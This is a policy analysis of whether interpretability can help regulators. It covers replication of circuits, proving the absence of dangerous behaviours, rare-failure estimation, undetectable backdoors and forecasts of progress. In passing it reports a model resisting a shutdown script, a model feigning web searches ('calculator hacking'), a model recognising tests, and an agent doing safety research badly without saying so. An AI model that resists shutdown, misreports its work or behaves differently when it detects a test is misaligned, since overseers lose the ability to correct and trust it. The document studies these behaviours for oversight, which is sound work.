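This answer works for the whole collection but is weaker for the circuits an analyst would want to use. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, and there is no reason to expect two circuits that barely do the task to succeed on the same examples. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time. For those, a kappa near zero shows only that their few errors fell on different examples, which could happen even if they shared a mechanism. By contrast, the circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from the larger models kept 79 to 99% of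 the full model's accuracy. Neither study settles the question for the other's circuits. A good next step would be to run Makou and colleagues' exchange tests on the accurate circuits from Mahale's collection.

An evaluator can reduce the risk that a second analyst will disagree by describing what a computation does instead of listing its parts. The finding "The model copies the word that followed this phrase earlier" could still hold if the second analyst identified a different circuit, but "Connections 12 to 40 carry out the copying" probably would not.

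### Larger models

The most obvious objection to Mahale's study is that it covers only one small, old model and one task, as Mahale acknowledges. Mahale has pre-registered a repeat on Pythia-160M, with 924 searches and criteria for a successful replication. The repeat had not begun when the paper came out, and no result has appeared since. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about commercial models, since Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 small.

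The limited evidence gives no reason to expect findings to be easier to reproduce in larger models. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in billion-weight Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and Paulo and Belrose found fewer matching features in their largest model. That model also had the largest autoencoder, and larger autoencoders tend to produce fewer matches, so model size may not be the whole reason.

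### Claims that are easier to repeat

Some conclusions vary less between analyses than circuits do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The best single feature for detecting a concept named in advance did about as well with the smaller training sets as with the largest. But only 2% of individual features matched those of the largest run on Gemma 2 2B when training used 5 million tokens, and 29% when it used 50 million. Two analysts could therefore agree that a model's activations reveal a named concept while disagreeing about nearly every feature.

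Probes should benefit from the same effect, because they are built to detect a property named in advance. Probes with similar scores can pick out different directions, so an evaluator should report the scores and avoid claims about the direction. Repeating a probe can also expose mistakes. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the best-known deception probe, got a lower detection rate, and traced the difference to an apparent error in the original code. Disagreements about circuits rarely have such a clear explanation.

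Behavioural confirmation is better still. In the earlier film example, 60 of the suspect model's 200 answers contained a recommendation, against 4 of the comparison model's. If the true rate is 30%, a second analyst with 200 new prompts of the same kind would count between about 47 and 73 recommendations 95% of the time, far more than the comparison model's 4. A different kind of prompt could shift the rate by more than this, so the analysts should agree on the kind of prompt first, though they don't need to agree on layers, features or seeds.

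### Protocols, benchmarks and continuous review

A regulator could try to prevent disagreement by prescribing a single method, but prescribing only part of it would not help much. In Mahale's study, fixing the measure of performance, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate only from 73% to 59%. A regulator could also easily fix the wrong choice. The way of disabling connections and the altered prompts together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, but fixing the way of disabling connections lowered the flip rate by only 3 percentage points.

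A protocol should fix the main analysis before anyone sees the results, so that neither the regulator nor the developer can pick the settings that suit it. Analysts should then run the alternatives to see whether the conclusion holds. Prescribing every choice instead would make analysts agree almost by definition, but the developer could ask why the regulator chose that method and not one that gives the opposite answer.

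Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share at least 89 to meet that threshold. They offer it as a tentative guideline, and their own average of 0.56 is well below it. The threshold might be too strict, because it would reject circuits that look different but do the same job, as Makou and colleagues' circuits seem to.

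Repeating the analysis and keeping what recurs is more promising. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues built an autoencoder from recurring features with no apparent loss of quality. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's scoring method produces circuits that vary less, or at least no more, when the prompts change. These methods reduce random variation, but they can't remove an error that every run shares. They also take a lot of computation. Makou and colleagues' searches took about 736 hours of processor time on models of no more than 1.4 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b is more than 80 times that size.

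Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same problems, but a method that ranks well may do poorly on a new case. Makou and colleagues note that a method called EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. On their copying task, with circuits of the same size, it recovered only 2 to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while an older method recovered 79 to 99%. Benchmarks can also fail to detect differences between results. The autoencoders that Ghosh and colleagues compared often had similar scores on a standard benchmark even though few of their features matched.

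Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing findings after publication. They propose a public platform for failed replications, criticisms and partial results, which now tend to get lost in forum threads and private messages. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, such as trying every method on a randomised model to check that it finds nothing there. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. This could be especially useful to a regulator, who could look up which findings relied on a faulty result when someone finds an error like the one in the deception probe's code.

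The platform would need many volunteers, and Lan and colleagues advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested it in practice. The platform would also do little to check findings about a proprietary model, because outsiders can't repeat an analysis without the weights. A regulator that has the weights could instead give the model and the question to two teams that don't see each other's work. This would cost about twice as much as using one team, but the regulator would learn of a disagreement before the developer's experts did.

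## Whether a dangerous capability or goal can be shown absent

Two teams that both find nothing wrong with a model may have missed the same thing. This matters when a regulator has to establish that a dangerous behaviour is absent rather than present. For example, a developer might say that retraining has removed the behaviour and ask to put the model back on the market.

To show that a behaviour is present, an evaluator needs one confirmed instance. If a model writes a working computer virus, the evaluator knows it can do so without testing anything else. A claim that a behaviour is absent covers every input the model could receive, so its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the behaviour. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, then truthfully reports that a search found nothing. That chance falls to 0.6% if the search would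 find the behaviour 95% of the time, but only to 9.2% if it would find it 9% of the time.

### What a search of the activations can miss

For a commercial model, nobody knows how likely a search of the model's internals is to succeed, because nobody has a complete list of what the model represents. An evaluator could train a sparse autoencoder and read its feature labels, but a misleading label could make them skip the relevant feature, such as the one that appeared to be about chemistry in the replicated auditing game.

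The relevant feature may also be missing from the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. To imitate the long tail of rare features in real models, some features were active in about one example in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones.

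Real activations may be easier to take apart than these artificial ones, but the usual scores would not show whether they are. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at random or nearly random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A developer could submit an autoencoder that scores well but misses most of what the model represents.

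A larger autoencoder would find more features, but it may still fail to rebuild part of the model's activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, meaning the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. They could predict about half of the error from the original activation with a simple linear formula, and some of that half seems to consist of features that a larger autoencoder would learn. As the autoencoders grew, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they examined most closely. It also affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so an evaluator can't dismiss it as noise.

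Training autoencoders on a single subject helps somewhat. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left less unexplained on such text than general-purpose ones did. An evaluator worried about biological weapons could try training them on biology text, though this requires knowing which subject to worry about.

A behaviour can also depend on many components at once. For example, a model might have 30 components that each add 0.05 to a total, and misbehave whenever the total is at least 1. With all 30 active, the total is 1.5. Removing any one of them lowers the total only to 1.45 and doesn't change the behaviour, so an evaluator who tests them individually could easily conclude that none of them matters. The misbehaviour stops only when the evaluator removes at least 11 together.

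Finally, an autoencoder can learn only from inputs that somebody ran through the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has about a 61% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size. A secret trigger phrase could easily be rarer than such a feature.

### What random sampling can show

Sampling a model's answers gives a much clearer result. If a fraction p of the answers are failures, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

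(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, even if they don't understand how the model works.

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it when a particular side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that this absence does not show that the drug never causes the side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters for AI models too. If the grader that reads a model's answers catches only 60% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean answers give a limit of 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

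Even a 0.1% failure rate may be far too high, because a service that handles 10 million conversations a day could have 10,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to one in 10 million, the evaluator would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so a test on exam questions gives a limit only for the failure rate on exam questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to make its test inputs closer to real use. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier ChatGPT model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and look for new kinds.

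Researchers preregistered a claim that no new kind of misaligned behaviour by GPT-5.4 would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. An audit of real conversations after release found none. This is probably the most careful absence claim so far, but the data left out business customers, coding agents, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. The evidence that the audit would notice a new behaviour also comes from a single earlier case, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search.

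Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real service, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. A regulator who had relied on the simulation would have accepted a limit that was far too low, even though the users' messages were real.

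An outside evaluator can make similar predictions without the company's records. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Inspecting a model's internals gives no comparable limit. Sampling works because the evaluator draws at random from the population the claim is about. If an evaluator drew 3,000 features at random from an autoencoder with 16 million and found nothing dangerous, they could conclude only that fewer than 0.1% of its features, or 16,000, are dangerous, and a single one might be enough to cause harm. That conclusion also would not cover features the autoencoder had failed to learn, which Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest are mostly the rare ones.

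### Ruling out capabilities and ruling out goals

Capabilities are easier to rule out than goals because an evaluator can try to bring them out by writing better prompts, giving the model tools or training it a little on worked examples. Such training exposed one of the underperforming models in the sandbagging games. If these methods fail, the evaluator can report that a team with a given budget, set of tools and amount of time could not get the model to do the task. This falls short of proof because somebody may find a better method later. But a regulator can compare the team's effort with the effort an attacker is likely to make, and can repeat the test when methods improve.

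This approach does not work well for goals, because an evaluator who trains a model on examples of sabotage until it sabotages something may have created the aim. Good behaviour doesn't show that a goal is absent either, since a model waiting for a better opportunity could give the same answers in every test as a model with no hidden aim.

Standard tests are also easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It could often recognise a test by its format, such as a request for a file called solution.py. Simulated deployment was much harder to recognise as a test, with rates of test recognition within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

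Good behaviour is more informative when the inputs are realistic, but it does not rule out a hidden goal. In the simulation, the model writes one reply in an ordinary conversation. A model that wanted to copy its own weights, for example, might have no chance to do so there. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

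### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When failures are rarer than one in n, a random sample of n answers will usually contain none. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Several groups have looked for better methods, some of which use the weights.

One option is to make the failure more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by steering a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampling answers from that version, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the unsafe version. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely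 to write each of those. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would most likely include no harmful ones, but this method can estimate a probability that small from 500 answers. In general, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

This is one of the better arguments for giving an evaluator the weights, because the saving is measurable and nobody has to interpret what the steering direction means. The results also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote only its most likely reply. When it wrote 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. But each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request, and Angell and colleagues found that even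 an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompts instead, which requires no access to the weights. They generate prompts by a fixed mathematical procedure, keep those that produce the worst answers, create variations of them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, answers that survive six rounds have a probability of about one in a million. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the only behaviour studied in those two models was excessively long answers. The probability depends on how the prompts are generated as well as on the model, and Eshra and colleagues say it should not be read as a rate in real use.

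Both methods have to find some failures before they can estimate how common failures are. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't, which fits a statistical distribution to a model's activations and extrapolates to values that none of the samples reached. They tested it on models with one to four layers, counting it as a "failure" when the model predicted a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Extrapolation did better than ordinary sampling but worse than searching for inputs that caused the failure.

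In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the two approaches on the same small models. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no failing input and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Extrapolation avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which moves step by step through the space of activations, was closer on average but less consistent from token to token. A regulator would probably prefer overestimates, because a false zero can't be distinguished from a finding of absence.

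The most ambitious work estimates a model's outputs without running any inputs through it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with a mathematical description of all possible inputs and calculates how each layer's weights transform it. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A regulator would ideally want the probability of a rare failure calculated this way, directly from the weights. But the method works only for simple networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained networks will require a record of how training changed the weights, which a regulator holding only the finished model would not have.

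### Proofs built from explanations

A proof would be better than an estimate, and for a small enough model, checking every input provides one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) trained 151 one-layer models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proved that the models were right 99.92% of the time on average. This does not scale to language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

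They therefore tried to replace most of the checking with an explanation. The models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. A proof that used the basic structure of the model took about four million times less computation than checking everything, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation took about a sixteenth as much computation as the first proof, but guaranteed only 70.2%. Some other shortcuts guaranteed practically nothing.

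The guarantees weakened because the explanation left out small, apparently random contributions from the rest of the model. A proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these, even if they nearly always cancel out. Even in this tiny case, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows about 790,000 wrong answers, whereas the models gave about 13,000. The proof would not rule out a hidden behaviour that affected 4% of inputs.

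*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can test an explanation from any source, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee. It cites two later papers that use the method, including the work on group-operation networks that reconciled two conflicting explanations. Nobody has yet produced a useful guarantee of this kind for a commercial language model. Gross and colleagues could also state exactly what a correct answer was, whereas proving that a model never helps to build a weapon would first require an equally precise definition of "helps".

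Some of the obstacles are mathematical. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, so a readable summary of a large model can't be right about everything the model does. But the theorem doesn't show that the differences are dangerous, and showing that a capability or goal is absent requires establishing only one fact about the model. If a program's last step deletes every web address from the output, its users can be sure it never prints one, even if they understand nothing else about the program.

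*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant hidden behaviours that no efficient test can detect, in some cases even with access to the weights. No efficient test can therefore reliably rule out such behaviours in a model whose developer might be malicious. The theorem covers only deliberate planting. It does not show that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviours, or that accidental flaws are hard to find.

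### Acting without proof of absence

Orgad and colleagues are generally optimistic that interpretability can be useful in practice. Yet in May 2026 they called the problem of verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved", even when the weights are public. They also argue that testing from outside is not enough, and that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability.

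Regulators in other industries don't wait for proof that a harm is absent. If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none has a certain reaction, the reaction could still affect up to one patient in 500. The regulator may approve the drug anyway if the benefits justify that risk, and then keep watching for reports of harm.

Aviation regulators require a much lower risk, generally no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would destroy a large airliner. Test flights could not show this, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers rely largely on analysis instead. For example, if two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

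Interpretability could in principle do for AI models what this analysis does for aircraft. But aircraft engineers designed the parts, know how often they fail, and can check whether one fault would disable both systems. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of a large language model. Models also differ from drugs, because a model may detect that it is being tested, and users may search for the one input that makes it dangerous. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a trigger that works on one copy can work on all of them. These differences are good reasons to set a lower tolerable risk for the worst harms and to trust a clean test record less.

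The earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden behaviour, illustrates how much interpretability could add to such a case today. Suppose behavioural tests catch 70 of the 100 and there are no false alarms. Of the 930 models that pass, 30 (3.2%) have the behaviour. If an internal search then catches 9 of those 30, the share falls to 2.3%. To reach a tolerable risk of 1%, the search would have to catch 21 of the 30. Nobody has shown that any method can do this for commercial models, so an internal search that finds nothing should count for little at present.

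Interpretability can contribute more by improving the other evidence. Steering can make rare failures common enough to count, as in Angell and colleagues' work. If a model's activations show signs that it recognised a test, the regulator would have reason to give its good behaviour less weight. The regulator could also delay approval after an internal warning while the evaluator looks for the behaviour itself.

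The regulator should also claim no more in its conclusion than the evidence supports. For example, it could replace "the model does not sabotage code" with a statement that, in 100,000 coding tasks drawn from last month's traffic, a grader that catches about 80% of known sabotage found none, which puts the rate of sabotage on such tasks below about one in 27,000. The developer can check that statement, and everyone can see that it would need redoing if the model or its users changed.

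## Forecasts of when the methods will be reliable enough

A regulator that wants its own interpretability team has to hire specialists, obtain secure computers and learn to run companies' models. That could easily take two years, so the decision to start depends on what the methods will be able to do in 2028 as well as what they can do now. Researchers disagree about how capable the methods will be by then, and some who once expected a great deal now expect less.

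### Amodei's medical scan

The best-known forecast is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei compared the field's aim to a very precise MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, treat it, and scan it again, much as doctors do with patients.

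In the essay, Amodei writes that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. This forecast is separate from Anthropic's own goal, which was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei feared that 5 to 10 years might be too long to wait, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

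Amodei cited several recent results as evidence. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers had also traced a few circuits, including one that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Several teams had found the planted flaw in the 2025 auditing game, some with help from interpretability tools.

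These results show that the methods were improving quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of how far the methods still had to go. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, and 30 million is only 3% of that. Researchers had traced a few circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. The auditing game tested the right ability, but on only one model with one flaw, and the successful teams relied heavily on the training data.

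In the essay, Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models, because it was not clear what a law should require. He instead wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported export controls on chips, which he thought might give democracies a lead of a year or two over China. They could then spend part of that lead waiting for interpretability to mature.

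### The 2027 aim, a year and a half later

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). By then, Anthropic could identify "tens of millions" of features, about as many as in the earlier essay, and had begun using interpretability in audits before release. The count is no longer a good measure of progress, since researchers have moved on to circuits and written descriptions. Amodei still described interpretability's main benefit, working out what a model would do in situations nobody can test, as available "in principle".

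By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that governments be able to block a release. The essay does not mention interpretability, so these rules would not have to wait for its methods to become reliable.

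In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities and argued that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from the time. The comparison used for interpretability had also changed from an MRI scan to an fMRI scan, which infers brain activity from blood flow and gives a blurrier picture. According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), Amodei conceded that the methods do not always give a clear answer and that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. Amodei thought a focused effort could improve this a great deal in one to two years, which is a later date than the original target and a vaguer goal.

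In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". The essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Interpretability is not one of them, though it could help with several.

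A tool might detect most problems without explaining most of the model, so understanding only a tiny fraction of a model does not by itself mean that the 2027 aim has failed. But researchers can test whether tools meet the aim only on planted flaws. On the easiest *AuditBench* models, an automated investigator succeeded in about half of its runs, even with ten guesses per run. In the replay of the 2025 auditing game without the training data, the success rate rose from under 3% to no more than 15%.

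That is real progress on a hard task, but it is still far from reliably detecting most problems. The April 2025 essay also predicted that scans would become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, but internal evidence still plays a small part in the company's main judgements of risk. Anthropic will probably miss its aim whether "by 2027" means the start of that year, which is less than a month away, or the end.

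### Nanda's argument for several layers

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded to Amodei in May 2025. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, and now rejected both ideas. The argument has four premises:

1. The methods make errors. They miss some concepts and mislabel others, and much of what a model does may consist of messy special cases that they cannot untangle.
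2. Researchers have no ground truth for what happens inside a model, so they measure their progress with imperfect substitutes.
3. Absence is very hard to prove, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.
4. Black-box methods have weaknesses that are just as deep, since a model may recognise a test or pretend to obey.

Nanda concludes that neither approach will be highly reliable, at least for systems far more capable than people. He therefore argues that developers should combine many imperfect safeguards, with interpretability as one of them.

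The argument depends most on its fourth premise. People who favour interpretability often argue that because a deceptive model can fake its answers, only its internals can be trusted. Nanda agrees that a model can fake its answers but objects to the conclusion, because interpretability cannot meet the standard being applied to behavioural tests either.

Nanda first presented this as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. After reading Amodei's essay more closely, Nanda acknowledged that it does not explicitly make that claim, and changed the framing but kept the argument. Their positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Amodei's January essay also recommends pursuing safety in several independent ways. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, while Anthropic's target was to detect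 "most" problems. A tool that found 70% of problems could meet Anthropic's target and still be only one of Nanda's layers. If each layer caught 80% of problems and their errors were independent, it would take five layers to reach 99.9%.

The first two premises describe today's methods, which may improve, and Nanda says he is unsure about the long run. The third will hold for any method that leaves part of the model unexplained, but it matters less to a regulator trying to show that a problem exists.

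In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Wiblin, Nanda called the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead" but still expected the methods to be fairly useful. The interview's introduction suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help. Such a tool would have an 81% chance of detecting a randomly chosen concept in a single test. If it always missed the same tenth of the concepts, repeating the test could raise this chance to at most 90%.

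Nanda also gave an example of how a striking result can mislead. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But the edit may have drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. If someone told the edited model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks that "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, usually just suppresses it. If a developer tells a regulator that it has removed a model's knowledge of biological weapons, the regulator should fine-tune the model to see whether the knowledge comes back.

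### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes how Nanda's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, chooses those where it has an advantage over other researchers, and measures its progress by experiment.

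Nanda described to Wiblin an investigation into a model that, while working through maths problems, sometimes stopped a script from shutting it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The team began with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and found that it seemed to be prioritising the problems over the instruction. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, it stopped resisting. They did not need to examine the activations. A second analyst could repeat this work in an afternoon, which makes it a good example for regulators to follow.

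The change of strategy is evidence against the optimistic forecasts because it comes from people with strong reasons to want the ambitious version to succeed. It doesn't show that the ambitious version is impossible, since a team can also drop a goal because progress is too slow, and other groups are still pursuing this one. But even at Anthropic, some researchers don't rely on it. Bumpers, a plan proposed in a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, assumes that developers will have to "muddle through" without deep understanding and that detecting misalignment is tractable anyway.

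*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by Sharkey and colleagues in January 2025, listed problems the field had not yet solved. Researchers needed better ways to divide a network into meaningful parts, and a theory of what those parts are. They also needed ways to check their explanations and to apply them to practical goals, such as monitoring a model or predicting its behaviour. The paper also listed social problems, including how to turn research results into something policymakers can use.

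A list like this is a better guide to progress than a date, because a regulator can check each item. Researchers can now split the weights of larger models into simpler pieces, and *AuditBench* gives them a shared set of planted flaws to practise on. They have made less progress on checking explanations, since two competent analysts can still get different circuits from the same small model.

### What governments should pay for

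Two American policy groups want the government to speed up interpretability research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends more federal funding, through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the resulting tools. It also recommends that agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups sign research agreements to look for security flaws in models and try to fix them. It says agencies buying AI for high-stakes work should prefer models that are easier to interpret.

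The memo argues for urgency by comparing Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years with predictions that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027. It attributes the 5-to-10-year estimate to "AI companies", though the only source is Amodei's essay. It also acknowledges that the buying preference requires ranking models by interpretability, which nobody can yet do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) considers comprehensive interpretability unlikely, citing a feature that researchers had labelled "word starts with the letter S" but that often failed to respond to the word "short". It still recommends funding research for the partial insight it can provide. It also recommends placing AI experts across government agencies and creating a standard format for developers to report what they know about their models' internals, and suggests tax credits or buying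 preferences for models whose developers can demonstrate some understanding of them.

Rewarding developers for interpretability tools, for example with tax credits, would be risky now. Sparse autoencoders with largely random parts can score almost as well for interpretability as properly trained ones, so a developer might collect a credit for a tool that misses most of what its model represents. Hiring experts is safer, because people who can recognise a bad tool will be useful whether or not the methods become reliable.

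Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that anyone will ever fully explain a neural network. Ball compares networks to markets and evolution, which produce order that nobody designed. Such systems may be "computationally irreducible", the scientist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can predict without running it step by step. Ball concludes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well".

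This is a good argument against a law that demands complete explanations. It is much weaker against a regulator looking for one property, because people can often predict some features of a system without being able to predict its details. Forecasters know that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day. Ball also expects engineers to make AI models fairly, perhaps very, predictable, and that may be enough for a regulator.

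### What could change the forecasts

The biggest uncertainty is how much AI agents will speed up the research. Nanda declined to predict what large numbers of highly capable AI researchers might achieve. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. Even with that help, Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to work out how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Christiano and Lifland are discussing a harder problem than detecting most flaws in today's models, so the tools could become good enough for a regulator even if both are right about superintelligence.

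AI agents can already propose explanations quickly, but someone has to check them. If checking takes half of all research time and agents can't speed it up, even instant proposals would only double the pace of research. Agents could help with checking, for example by building thousands of models with planted flaws. But this would not show how well a method finds flaws that arise naturally. An agent might also do the work badly without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research.

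Developers could instead build models that are easier to interpret. Small models with mostly zero weights suggest this is possible, but Ball, following Wolfram, expects more understandable networks to be less powerful. If so, companies have little reason to build them unless large customers or regulators demand it. An easier step would be to keep models' written reasoning informative. Nanda called it remarkably convenient that models reason in English at all, and warned that developers could easily lose this advantage.

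The tools could also work less well on larger models. Amodei expects these models to contain more concepts, and in September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. Each new model may need new autoencoders and probes, so a regulator's tools could go out of date with every release. But simple deception probes tended to work better on more capable models, and the language models that describe activations in words should improve as language models in general do. It is therefore unclear whether the methods will become more or less reliable overall as models grow.

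### Planning before the forecasts are settled

For each forecast, the table shows how a regulator would act if it knew the forecast was right, and what it could look for by the end of 2027.

| Forecast | What the regulator would do | Evidence for it by the end of 2027 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools detect most problems by the end of 2027 | Build a full team now and prepare to require internal checks before release | Outsiders with the weights name most planted flaws on their first guess, with few false alarms | Tools add little to good questioning when models conceal their flaws |
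| A reliable scan arrives between 2030 and 2035 | Fund research, keep a small team, and have developers preserve old models for later analysis | Success rates on comparable tests rise clearly from year to year | Success rates stay flat, or fall on newer models |
| Tools remain one useful layer | Spend mostly on behavioural tests and use the tools to direct them | Tools catch some flaws that good questioning misses | Tools catch nearly everything, or nothing extra |
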